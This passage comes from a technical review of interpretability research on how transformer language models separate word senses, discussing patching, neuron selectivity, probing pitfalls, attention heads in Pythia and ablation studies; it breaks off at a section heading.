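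How much this shows depends on where in the sentence they read the prediction, which they don't state. Suppose they read it at "bank", the word they patched. After the last layer, the model uses only the hidden state of "bank" to predict the next token at that position. Replacing it with the hidden state from the other sentence therefore reproduces that sentence's prediction exactly, in any transformer and for any word, ambiguous or not. If the patch is made a few layers earlier, the prediction has little chance to change, so one would expect a match of about 95% almost from the setup alone.

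The team almost certainly read the prediction at the patched word, "bank", because the effect of patching grew to its maximum in late layers. If they had read the prediction at the end of the sentence, the effect should have shrunk in those layers. A late patch at "bank" could then change the prediction only if attention in the few remaining layers moved the information to the last word, and a patch after the final layer could have no effect.

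The results for the middle layers are more informative because, in Qwen, at least 15 layers still ran after each middle-layer patch and could have restored the original prediction by attending to the original context. About two thirds of the top tokens still matched the source sentence, so the middle layers hold information from the context that affects what the model predicts next.

That information could be the word's part of speech rather than its sense, since many pairs change both. For example, "arm" is a noun in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and a verb in "They decided to arm the guards". A hidden state that recorded only this grammatical difference would still change the likely next words.

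The example pair in the article, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", has the same problem as the "pen" pair, so swapping the hidden states of "bank" does nothing. The full list of sentences has a better pair, "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". A stronger experiment would patch "bank" in sentences like these and measure the prediction several words later, after wording that both sentences share. It would also swap hidden states between sentences that use "bank" in the same sense, to see how much a patch changes the prediction when the meaning stays the same.

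In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the hidden states at one layer to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two sentences disappeared from later layers. Zeroing an early layer's states removed nearly all of the cosine distance in GPT-2 and Qwen, while zeroing a late layer's states removed about 10% in GPT-2 and 5% in Qwen. In Llama, zeroing never removed more than about 14% of the cosine distance, but it removed 95% to 100% of the KL divergence at every depth. The team found no architectural explanation for the difference between models, since Llama and Qwen have similar designs. Zeroing a hidden state is a crude intervention because it deletes the starting embedding and everything earlier layers added, as well as the layer's own contribution.

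### The best layer depends on the model

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, did include same-sense pairs. They had GPT-4o write ten English sentences for each of the two meanings of 100 homonyms, and people with linguistic training checked them. For each layer, the team calculated a disambiguation score, or D-score:

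D-score = adjusted same-sense similarity − adjusted cross-sense similarity

Here similarity is 90 minus the angle in degrees between two hidden states, and the adjustment subtracts a baseline, which is the similarity of randomly chosen words from the same sentences. If same-sense occurrences are 30 degrees apart on average, different-sense occurrences are 45 degrees apart, and the two baselines are equal, the D-score is 15. Ma and colleagues prefer angles because cosine compresses small differences. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to about 8 degrees, and 0.90 to about 26.

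They tested 21 models, including these:

| Model | Best layer for English | Number of layers | D-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 7 | 12 | 18.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 12 | 24 | 25.3 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 28 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 32 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 28 | 14.0 |

The late fall that Scott and colleagues found appears here in Llama and Qwen too, so it doesn't depend on leaving out same-sense pairs. But Llama's peak comes only about a fifth of the way through the network, rather than in the middle. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, the last layer separates the senses best, so not all left-to-right models show the fall. Always using the middle layer would be a bad choice for several of these models.

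Larger models didn't reliably score higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 15.1, slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter version. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT with fewer than half a billion parameters, scored highest. Ma and colleagues credit its ability to read context in both directions. The comparison is not quite fair to left-to-right models, since any cue that comes after the homonym helps only DeBERTa.

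Almost everywhere, the models also separated a homonym's two meanings more clearly when they were different parts of speech, as they were for half of the homonyms. Scores were lower for Chinese homonyms, and the curves were almost flat in the GPT-2 models, whose best scores were between 1.5 and 2.6.

### When a model's ratings and its vectors disagree

In 2024, Capone and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, to rate how similar a polyseme's meaning was in two sentences. The sentences and human ratings came from Haber and Poesio's *Patterns of Polysemy and Homonymy in Contextualised Language Models*. According to Scott and colleagues, the models' ratings agreed moderately with people's, but only weakly with the similarity of the models' own hidden states for the word. The models' answers thus reflected differences in meaning that their hidden states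 didn't clearly show.

Scott and colleagues propose the late fall in distance as the mechanism. If hidden states move closer together while predictions move apart, a similarity measured in late layers will miss distinctions that the model still uses. The two-vector example shows that this can happen, but not that it happened in these models. The model also gives its rating after reading both sentences and the question, so the rating can reflect cues that came too late to affect the ambiguous word's hidden state. The narrow cone could weaken the correlation too.

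How well a model's hidden states match its answers also depends on the type of question. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 17.5 million trials on eight instruction-tuned models with a shared vocabulary of 5,000 words. In some trials the model chose which words were more similar, and in others it named words it associated with a given word. The forced choices matched the similarity of the hidden states substantially better than the free associations did. The trials used single words without sentences, so this result doesn't contradict Capone and colleagues.

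## Telling a neuron that responds to a word from one that responds to a meaning

Cosine distance compares whole vectors, so it doesn't show what individual neurons respond to. A neuron that is active for both senses of "bank" may look polysemantic when it only detects the word.

Some neurons do detect particular words. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons activate on the same inputs in all of them. The most common type among these responds to one particular word or part of a word. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) counted 5,351 neurons in a 66-billion-parameter model that each detect a few tokens, usually variants of one word, regardless of the preceding text.

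Ait Hou and Hwa argue that standard measures of polysemanticity wrongly count neurons that respond to a word, whatever its meaning, as evidence of superposition. They tested this on nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, using 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from SemCor.

### Same word or same meaning

Their design compares pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither:

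| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and "kick" |

For each sentence, they recorded the activations of a layer's MLP neurons at the word's last token. They measured the overlap between two sentences as the cosine similarity of these activations. In every model, overlap was highest for pairs that shared both word and meaning, followed by pairs that shared only the word, pairs that shared only the meaning, and unrelated pairs. Two other measures of overlap gave the same order.

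The lexical contribution ratio summarises the four averages in one number:

R = (overlap with same word only − overlap with same meaning only) / (overlap with both − overlap with neither)

Averaged over the layers of LLaMA-2-70B, the overlap was 0.117 when only the word was the same and 0.076 when only the meaning was the same, and the ratio was 0.45. The numerator is the difference between the two overlaps, 0.041, so the denominator, the full range, must be about 0.041 / 0.45 = 0.091.

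Despite its name, the ratio is not the share of overlap that comes from the word. Suppose that sharing the word adds w to the overlap, sharing the meaning adds m, and the two effects simply add up. Then

R = (w − m) / (w + m)

A ratio of 0 means that word and meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of 1 means that meaning contributes nothing. For LLaMA-2-70B, w − m is 0.041 and w + m is 0.091, so the word's contribution (w) is 0.066 and the meaning's (m) is 0.025. The word contributes about 72% of the range.

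This split is rough, because the two effects may not add up. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the interaction between them is below 0.04 in every model and call that small, but 0.04 is almost half of LLaMA-2-70B's range. The finding that a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning doesn't require the effects to add up, but it does depend on the synonyms, which came from WordNet and were available for only 251 of the 407 words. Near-synonyms often differ in grammar and typical context, which could lower their overlap even if the neurons respond to meaning.

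### The comparison with the starting embeddings

Two occurrences of the same token start with identical embeddings, whatever they mean, so the ratio must be high before the network does any processing. As a control, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the ratio from the embeddings alone. They reason that a higher ratio inside the network would indicate that the effect does not come only from the input.

| Model | Embeddings | First layer | Lowest value in any layer |
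|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| BERT-base | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |

GPT-2 Small's ratio exceeds its baseline only in the first layer, by 0.022, and drops to 0.629 in the second. BERT and ELECTRA, which use context from both directions, never reach their baselines. The larger left-to-right models start above theirs, but by the sixth layer the ratio falls to 0.516 in Pythia-12B and 0.406 in LLaMA-2-13B.

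Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the network amplifies the effect of word form, but their control supports this only for the first layer of the left-to-right models. In the rest of the network, the figures fit a simpler account, in which the embedding already contains word identity and later layers reduce its weight relative to meaning, though never enough to bring the ratio to zero.

The size of the ratio also depends on the test words. When Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the experiment on the Wikipedia sentences of CoarseWSD-20, GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.57 in the last. Both values are about 0.25 higher than on SemCor, although Ait Hou and Hwa describe the results as a close match. One likely reason for the difference is that CoarseWSD-20 contains only nouns, whereas 62% of the SemCor words are verbs, whose inflected forms have different tokens.

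### Sorting neurons by sense

To classify individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use a sense selectivity index. For a word with senses A and B, it is

SSI = |average activation on A − average activation on B| / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much the activation varies among sentences with the same sense. If a neuron's average activation is 1.2 for the financial "bank" and 0.4 for the river "bank", and the standard deviation is 0.2, its index is 4. A neuron is sense-selective if its index is above 2. It is sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. Many neurons are neither. A neuron may also be selective for "bank" but blind for "lamb".

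In GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, BERT and ELECTRA, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective. A typical layer of GPT-2 Small had about 23 such neurons out of 3,072. The true number could be higher, because SemCor is ordinary text, where the cue often comes after the ambiguous word, too late for GPT-2's neurons to respond to it.

Another result suggests the index can also count too many neurons as selective. The highest share, 1.80%, was in the first layer of Pythia-1B, which Ait Hou and Hwa attribute to the model's larger layers. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that Pythia's first layer depends only on the current token. Its MLP neurons have no access to context, so they can't distinguish the senses of "bank". They could still produce a high index if, for example, "banks" was more common in one sense and "bank" in the other. The rate of such false positives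 may be lower in other models, but 1.80% is about twice the highest share in any layer of the four smaller models.

A few more arise by chance. If a neuron's activations are normally distributed and unrelated to the sense, the index still exceeds 2 about 1.3% of the time with five sentences per sense, the minimum in this study, and about 0.03% of the time with ten, which is close to the average.

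As a check, Ait Hou and Hwa searched without sense labels for neurons that respond consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these word detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective, compared with 0.7% to 0.9% of all neurons. This supports their claim that word detectors mostly respond regardless of sense. However, the search method partly produces this result, because a neuron whose activation changes with the sense responds less consistently across the word's sentences and is therefore less likely to be selected.

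Correcting for word detectors reclassified only 10.4% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, on average across GPT-2's layers. Ait Hou and Hwa regard this as a lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 strongest detectors of each word. The neurons that remain flagged aren't necessarily evidence of superposition, since *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without it.

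### Neurons chosen with the test labels

Ait Hou and Hwa then trained probes to predict a word's sense from each group of neurons in GPT-2. They used leave-one-out testing, training each probe on all the sentences except one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for every sentence.

| Neurons given to the probe | Accuracy on sense |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% |
| Random | 68.9% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% |

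All three groups identified the word itself with around 85% accuracy. Word identity is therefore spread across many neurons, including the selective ones.

The 91.1% is hard to interpret because the team selected the neurons using sense labels and describes no separate set of sentences for testing the probes. The team may have used the same sentences to choose the neurons and test the probes, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Molecular signatures from omics data* warns that this can produce perfect scores even when the labels are random.

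*Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a genetics case with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 measurements for each. Leave-one-out testing gave error rates close to zero, but the errors were 15% to 20% higher on samples not used in the selection. In one reanalysis, the error rate was zero even after the researchers scrambled the labels. The risk of overfitting is at least as great for Ait Hou and Hwa, who had thousands of neurons to choose from and an average of about ten sentences per sense.

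The 41.9% for blind neurons has a different problem. It is below the 50% that guessing between two equally common senses should give. Leave-one-out testing alone can cause this. Suppose there are ten sentences about financial banks and ten about river banks. Holding out a financial sentence leaves nine financial sentences and ten river ones for training. A probe that learns nothing from the neurons will choose the more common sense, "river", and be wrong. The same happens in reverse for every river sentence, so the probe's accuracy is 0%.

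Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this effect on random data. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the general type of probe used here, averaged 0.23 on a scale where chance is 0.5. The 41.9% therefore doesn't show how much information the blind neurons carry about the sense. The same bias may have lowered the score for random neurons, but their 68.9% is the most trustworthy of the three because nobody used labels to choose them. It indicates that information about the sense extends well beyond the few selective neurons.

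A cleaner experiment would choose the neurons on some sentences and test them on others. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on CoarseWSD-20, with features instead of neurons. A model's output matrix turns a hidden state into logits, and He, Shen and colleagues got their features by splitting its rows into components that many tokens share. For each sense, they chose the eight features that best distinguished it in the training sentences, then tested those features on new sentences.

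| Information used | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Features chosen with shuffled labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| Full final hidden state | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

These scores weight each sense equally, so guessing would average about 41% over the 20 words. Shuffled labels gave almost exactly that score, as expected if no information leaks from the test sentences. A small group of components can therefore carry much of the information about a word's sense, but the full hidden state scored 5 to 12 points higher in all three models.

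### What a gain of 1.5 points is worth

Ait Hou and Hwa, by contrast, found that a classifier did slightly better on CoarseWSD-20 with GPT-2's sense-selective neurons (89.8%) than with all of the model's neurons (88.3%). With sense-blind neurons, it scored 83.6%. For Pythia-1B, the scores were 89.3% with selective neurons and 84.6% with blind ones.

In this experiment, "sense-selective" refers more loosely to the most selective quarter of neurons (768 per layer in GPT-2) rather than the 23 or so with an index above 2.

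The gain of 1.5 points reduces the error rate from 11.7% to 10.2%. For "digit", which has only 110 sentences in the dataset, a gain of that size would be fewer than two sentences. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a random quarter of the neurons. A classifier with 768 inputs is less prone to overfit the training sentences than one with 3,072, so even a random quarter might have beaten the full set. If the ranking of neurons used the labels of the test sentences, some of the gain comes from the same circularity as before.

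In older work, Loureiro and colleagues found that always choosing a word's most frequent sense was right 66.5% of the time on average. FastText, a simple classifier that averages vectors for the words in a sentence, scored 90.0% without any pretrained model, and versions of BERT scored 94.0% to 97.5%. FastText and BERT use the whole sentence, whereas GPT-2 has only the words up to the ambiguous one, so its 89.8% is respectable, though it doesn't make the selected neurons a competitive method of disambiguation.

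The 83.6% for sense-blind neurons is more revealing than the 1.5-point gain because it is well above the 66.5% from always choosing the most common sense. As a group, these neurons therefore carry considerable information about the sense. If activations are normally distributed and the senses are equally common, one neuron with an index of 0.4 identifies the sense 58% of the time, and 25 such neurons that vary independently would together reach 84%. Real neurons are not independent, so more of them would be needed, but GPT-2 has hundreds in each layer. Even if each neuron has a low index, the model may still distinguish the senses, and later layers may be able to read the distinction from the group.

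### Removing word identity

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for word identity in directions that combine many neurons. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activations of a synonym from those of the word. The difference should mostly reflect the word's form, since the meaning is roughly the same. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and removed the leading directions from the model's activations. In the table, the gap is the overlap when only the word is the same minus the overlap when only the meaning is the same.

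| Directions removed | Gap in GPT-2 | Ratio in GPT-2 | Gap in Pythia-1B | Ratio in Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

Ait Hou and Hwa state that removing 20 directions narrows the gap between same-word overlap and synonym overlap by 37% to 51%. Those percentages are the fall in the ratio, and the gap narrows by 60% to 66%. Ait Hou and Hwa also report that same-word overlap rose and synonym overlap fell, which would have widened the gap. The numbers are consistent only with same-word overlap falling and synonym overlap rising. One would also expect this from removing word identity, since occurrences of "bank" become less alike, and "bank" and "lender" become more alike.

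They call the subspace compact because 20 directions are less than 1% of GPT-2's 3,072 dimensions. But 62 difference vectors can span at most 62 dimensions, so 20 directions are almost a third of the maximum and 50 are most of it. The gap was therefore almost certain to disappear on those 62 words, and the team describes no test on words left out of the calculation. There is some evidence that the directions are more general. A subspace built from 393 pairs of words with similar embeddings, instead of WordNet synonyms, had an overlap of 0.19 to 0.25 with the original, compared with 0.026 for a random subspace.

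### What sense-blind neurons may be for

Ait Hou and Hwa accept that sense-blind neurons probably do something useful, such as representing a word before the model has resolved its meaning. In "The bank slid into the river", for instance, a left-to-right model has to keep both senses available at "bank".

A common word often has several tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes before it, so "on" and "On" start from different embeddings. Some word-detecting neurons respond to all the variants and others to only some. Most of these neurons are in the first two layers, where Gurnee and colleagues think they also provide an "extended" embedding with more room for information about the word than the original vector has.

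A model also needs the exact word to quote text. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models copy text by two separate routes, one for individual tokens and one for the meanings of whole words. When they ablated the attention heads that copy tokens, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated word for word. They did not test sense-blind MLP neurons, but removing word identity from a model's activations could plausibly have a similar effect. The model might write "lender" where the original text had "bank".

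## Finding the attention heads that read the disambiguating word

MLP neurons process each token separately, so they can respond to "lamb" as meat only if an attention head has already moved information from "marinated" to "lamb". To find such a head, an experimenter measures how strongly each head attends from the ambiguous word to the disambiguating word, and checks whether that attention develops in training when the model starts to separate senses. The experimenter then changes the sentences to see what the head responds to, and ablates the head. Rivière and Trott did all of this on the Pythia models. Their evidence that particular heads matter is clearest in the smallest model, which is also the worst at separating senses.

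### Attention in translation models and BERT

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) attributes the early popularity of attention as an explanation to the idea that a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much one word counts when the model computes the next vector for another. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, applied this idea to German nouns such as "Stelle", which can mean a job or a location. They found that a translation model attended more to the noun itself when the noun was ambiguous, although they had expected it to attend more to the surrounding words. In a transformer, the average weight on the noun was 0.74 for ambiguous nouns and 0.69 for nouns in general.

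They concluded that the encoder, the part of the model that reads the German sentence, had already separated the senses. Their follow-up, *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), supported this. A classifier judged whether a translation matched the noun's sense. It was right 63% of the time when given the starting embeddings and 97% when given the encoder's final hidden states. Inside the encoder, ambiguous nouns attended more to their context than other nouns did. The attention weights were averaged over all the heads in a layer, so they don't show which heads were responsible.

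Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested each of BERT's 144 attention heads by taking the word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of a grammatical relation. The best head for adjectives picked out the noun that the adjective modifies 75.6% of the time. But always choosing the next word was right 68.3% of the time, because English adjectives usually come right before their nouns. Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, whatever it was. A head that seems to pick out disambiguating words may therefore only be attending to whichever word comes before.

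### When Pythia learns to separate senses

The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. Their developers published copies of each model, called checkpoints, from many points in training. Rivière and Trott ran RAW-C's noun sentences through the models and calculated the cosine distance between the noun's hidden states in the two sentences of each pair. They then used linear regression to predict the human relatedness ratings from these distances. The regression's R² is the share of the variance in the ratings that the distances explain. Because the regression rescales the distances, a narrow cone that shrinks them all by a similar factor doesn't lower R².

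| Model | R² in the best layer |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.15 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.60 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.57 |
| Agreement between people | 0.64 |

The 410M model has about 3% as many parameters as the 12B model but does almost as well, so Rivière and Trott studied its attention heads. They also studied the heads of the 14M model, which was small enough to test at all 154 checkpoints.

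Performance jumps at around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models have processed 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The 14M model is close to its final score by step 2,000, but the larger models keep improving for much longer.

### Two candidates in the smallest model

Pythia-14M has only 24 heads, four in each of six layers. Head (3,2), the second head in layer 3, attends most strongly from the noun to the cue, with an average weight of 0.76 at the end of training. Its attention to the cue and that of head (3,1) both rise at about the same time as R². Layer 3 is also where this model separates the senses best.

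Changes in a single head's attention explained up to 77% of the variance in performance over training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85%, and anything that develops early and then levels off will correlate with performance.

A preference for normal word order and attention to the previous token also develop in the same period. Rivière and Trott compared the probabilities that the 14M model gives to phrases in normal and reversed order, such as "wooden beam" and "beam wooden". The preference for the normal order jumps at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and it predicts R² better than the training step does. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured attention to the previous token in ordinary stories, using four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters.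 Heads that specialise in attending to the previous token appeared between steps 512 and 2,000 in all four. The two candidates in layer 3 could simply be heads of this kind.

Rivière and Trott also examined nine more versions of the 14M model, each trained from a different random starting point. The timing was nearly the same in all of them, but the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half and in layer 4 in the rest. A finding about head (3,2) therefore applies to one trained copy of the model, and a different head may do the same job in another copy.

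### Changing the sentences

Three tests distinguish attention to cues from simpler patterns, such as attending to the previous token regardless of what it is. The first compares a head's attention to the cue with its average attention to the previous token throughout the sentence. The second puts filler words between the cue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The third changes the cue's part of speech. For example, the cue can be the verb "swung" in "He swung the bat", or the noun "pond" in "The pond was drained", which shows the sense of "drained".

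| Test | Head (3,1) in 14M | Head (3,2) in 14M | Heads in 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the cue than to previous tokens in general | Only earlier in training | Yes, to the end | 11 of 384 |
| "Friendly sort of lamb" | Still attends to "friendly" | Attends mainly to "of" | Several, including (1,14) and (6,4) |
| Cue is a verb | No | No | (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10) |
| Cue is a noun | Possibly, at around step 1,000 | No | The same four |

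Head (3,2) passes the first test but fails the second. It mostly attends to the previous word, though more strongly when that word is an adjective before a noun. This is enough to pass the first test because the test's average also includes pairs such as "She liked" and "liked the". Head (3,1) can attend to the adjective at a distance, but it doesn't respond to cues in general. In the 14M model, the heads that attend to verb cues are largely separate from those that attend to noun cues, and most of these heads are in layer 6.

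The third test changes the cue's position as well as the part of speech. In "swung the bat" and "pond was drained", the cue is two words before the ambiguous word instead of immediately before it. The change in position alone would make head (3,2) fail.

The heads of the 410M model are much more robust. Rivière and Trott ranked them by averaging five standardised scores for each head: how closely its attention followed R² during training, its result on the comparison with previous tokens, and its attention to the cue in each of the three kinds of altered sentence. Most heads scored low. The six highest were (1,14), (4,7), (1,3), (2,3), (6,10) and (1,13).

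Three of these six are in the first layer, where a head calculates its queries and keys directly from the starting embeddings. No earlier layer has added information about the rest of the sentence, so the head can select "marinated" based only on the two tokens and the distance between them. It can't have determined which sense of "lamb" is meant, but it may supply the information that later layers use to do so.

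### Ablating the heads

Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not whether the model needs it. Rivière and Trott therefore set the query and key matrices of the candidate heads to zero and measured R² again. After this change, a head's weights no longer depend on the words, but it still averages the tokens' values and adds the result to the hidden state. If all the scores become equal, "lamb" gives a weight of 0.2 to each of the five words in "She liked the marinated lamb", so it still receives some information from "marinated". The experiment tests whether the head's selection of the cue matters, although removing the head entirely might do more damage.

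The controls were other heads in the same layer, whose attention to the cue had not risen with performance. In layer 3 of the 14M model, zeroing the candidates lowered R² by 0.03 more than zeroing the controls, on average over training, a difference of about a fifth of the model's original score. Another version replaced the matrices with their values from the first training step, before the heads had learned anything. The difference was then 0.05, or about a third of the score. In both versions, the difference first appears at around step 1,000, which is better evidence of a causal role than the matching curves of attention and performance.

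The controls may not be a fair match, though. Zeroing the matrices changes a head a lot if it normally concentrates on one word, and very little if its attention is already spread out. Some of the difference could therefore come from how much zeroing changes each head. Controls that concentrate equally strongly on some other word would show whether it does.

Ablating (3,1) did more harm than ablating (3,2) early in training but less later, a change that Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". By the end, the model relied more on (3,2), even though that head fails the "sort of" test. However, they measured the harm only on RAW-C's original sentences, where a previous-word head is enough. Head (3,1) might matter more for the altered sentences, for which they had no human ratings.

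In the 410M model, the extra loss averaged about 0.001 across all layers, roughly thirty times smaller than in the 14M model. Most of the effect was in the first twelve layers. In layer 24, where this model separates the senses best, ablating the candidate heads did no more harm than ablating the control heads.

The clearest causal evidence comes from a model whose distances explain only 15% of the variance in human ratings. In the model that does the task well, the heads attend to the disambiguating word under many different conditions, but disabling them has almost no effect.

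### Redundancy or misleading attention

Rivière and Trott suggest that several heads in the 410M model do overlapping work. The model has 384 heads, sixteen times as many as the 14M model, so each head is a much smaller part of it. The six candidates are also all in the first six layers. The model keeps a separate hidden state for "marinated" at every layer, so any later head can attend to it and pass the information to "lamb" before layer 24.

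Research on another task shows that when some heads are removed, others can make up for most of the loss. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary", and three heads do much of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's 2.57-logit preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backup heads as well does almost twice as much damage as the sum of all these heads' separate effects.

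A backup head of this kind is hard to find because ablating it in the intact model may change nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The ranking no longer found the backups when they first removed three unrelated heads that did similar damage, instead of the main ones, so the backups' high ranks weren't just a result of mattering more in any damaged model.

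Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the same name task in Pythia-410M. They ablated the heads that retrieve the name until the heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits. The rest of the model more than compensated, leaving the final preference for the right name slightly stronger than before. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. An ablation that doesn't weaken the preference for the right answer in Pythia-410M could therefore weaken it substantially in a larger Pythia model. Nobody has tested this with ambiguous words.

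Some heads normally lower the score of a name that the model is about to predict. Most of the recovery at 410M came from these heads lowering it less after the damage, not from heads taking over the job. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly traces apparent self-repair in GPT-2's name task to heads that already oppose each other in the intact model. Gupta and colleagues measured predictions, not distances between hidden states, so it is unknown whether anything like this protects the hidden state of "lamb".

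The other explanation is that the candidate heads in the 410M model never did much to separate senses, even if they reliably attend to cues. Attention can have little effect on a model's output. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to a marker that separates two pieces of text, but from about layer 5, small changes in that attention hardly affect BERT's output. They suspect that a head attends to the marker when its function doesn't apply.

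Trott and Rivière (2026) add to this doubt in a follow-up study, *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*. They measured attention and R² in 24 BERT-type models, some of them multilingual. They expected models that attended more to the cue to disambiguate better, but found the reverse after controlling for model size, depth and other factors. They suggest that the better models may spread disambiguation over many heads, or that their measure of attention may be flawed. The second explanation deserves weight because they used the highest attention in any layer up to that point, which cannot fall with depth, and also included depth as a separate factor in the regression. When two factors rise together, the sign of either one's estimated effect is hard to trust. The result is also only a correlation, but it does not support using attention to the cue as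 a stand-in for disambiguation.

Ablation can show that an attention head is important without showing what it does, because one head can serve several functions (*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, 2026). Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, which had to add and subtract clock times. Ablating five heads badly damaged its answers, and restoring the most important head's activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Copying that head's activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition problem's answer by 1.21, as expected if the head carried the instruction to add. But copying it from another subtraction problem raised that log-probability by 1.34, so the head carried something about the prompt in general.

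An experimenter could run the same test on "lamb" by copying a head's output at that word from "marinated lamb" into "friendly lamb" and checking whether the hidden state moves towards the meat sense. Copying from "baby lamb" instead would control for the change of wording, because it keeps the animal sense.

For the 410M model, redundancy seems the more likely explanation, because the same model recovers so well on the name task. But in their discussion, Rivière and Trott describe ablating heads individually, which can't distinguish a head with good backups from a head that does little. Ablating the six candidates together and then searching for backups with Gong and colleagues' method would be a much better test.

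### "Marinated lamb" and "marinated pork"

All the nouns in these experiments are ambiguous, so, as Rivière and Trott point out, the results don't show whether the heads have anything to do with ambiguity. "Marinated" separates two senses of "lamb", but it can also describe "pork", which has only one sense. To predict text, a model has to combine the adjective with the noun in both cases. If head (3,1) attends to "marinated" as strongly from "pork" as from "lamb", it handles adjectives in general, and separating senses is one result.

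The existing evidence leans towards these heads not being specific to ambiguous words. The preference for "wooden beam" over "beam wooden" develops together with R² and has no obvious connection to ambiguity. In the 410M model, the first-layer heads have only a noun's starting embedding to indicate whether it is ambiguous. Tang and colleagues provide evidence against this view, finding that ambiguous nouns attend more to their context than nouns in general, but their two groups of nouns appeared in different sentences and could also differ in frequency or typical position.

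A proper comparison would put ambiguous and unambiguous nouns of similar frequency in the same sentence frame, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the marinated pork". It would also need to ablate the head, because equal attention to "marinated" could still affect the two nouns differently. RAW-C's ratings can't be used to score "pork", but the experimenter could measure how far the noun's hidden state moves when "marinated" replaces another adjective, and how much of that movement disappears without the head. If the reduction is the same for "pork" and "lamb", the head isn't specialised for ambiguous words, even if the model needs it to understand them.

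## Splitting activations into features with dictionary learning

By the middle layers, the hidden state of "lamb" is a sum of the word's starting embedding, information that attention heads copied from "marinated", and many other components. Dictionary learning methods separate such sums into parts. They search for a long list of directions from which any hidden state can be rebuilt by adding up just a few. This list is called the dictionary, though it is unrelated to dictionaries such as WordNet. Many of its entries are active for a word in all its senses, so a researcher can't always tell which sense of "bank" a model represented by checking which entry was active. The two main tests lead to different conclusions about how much a larger dictionary helps.

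### The senses of "tie"

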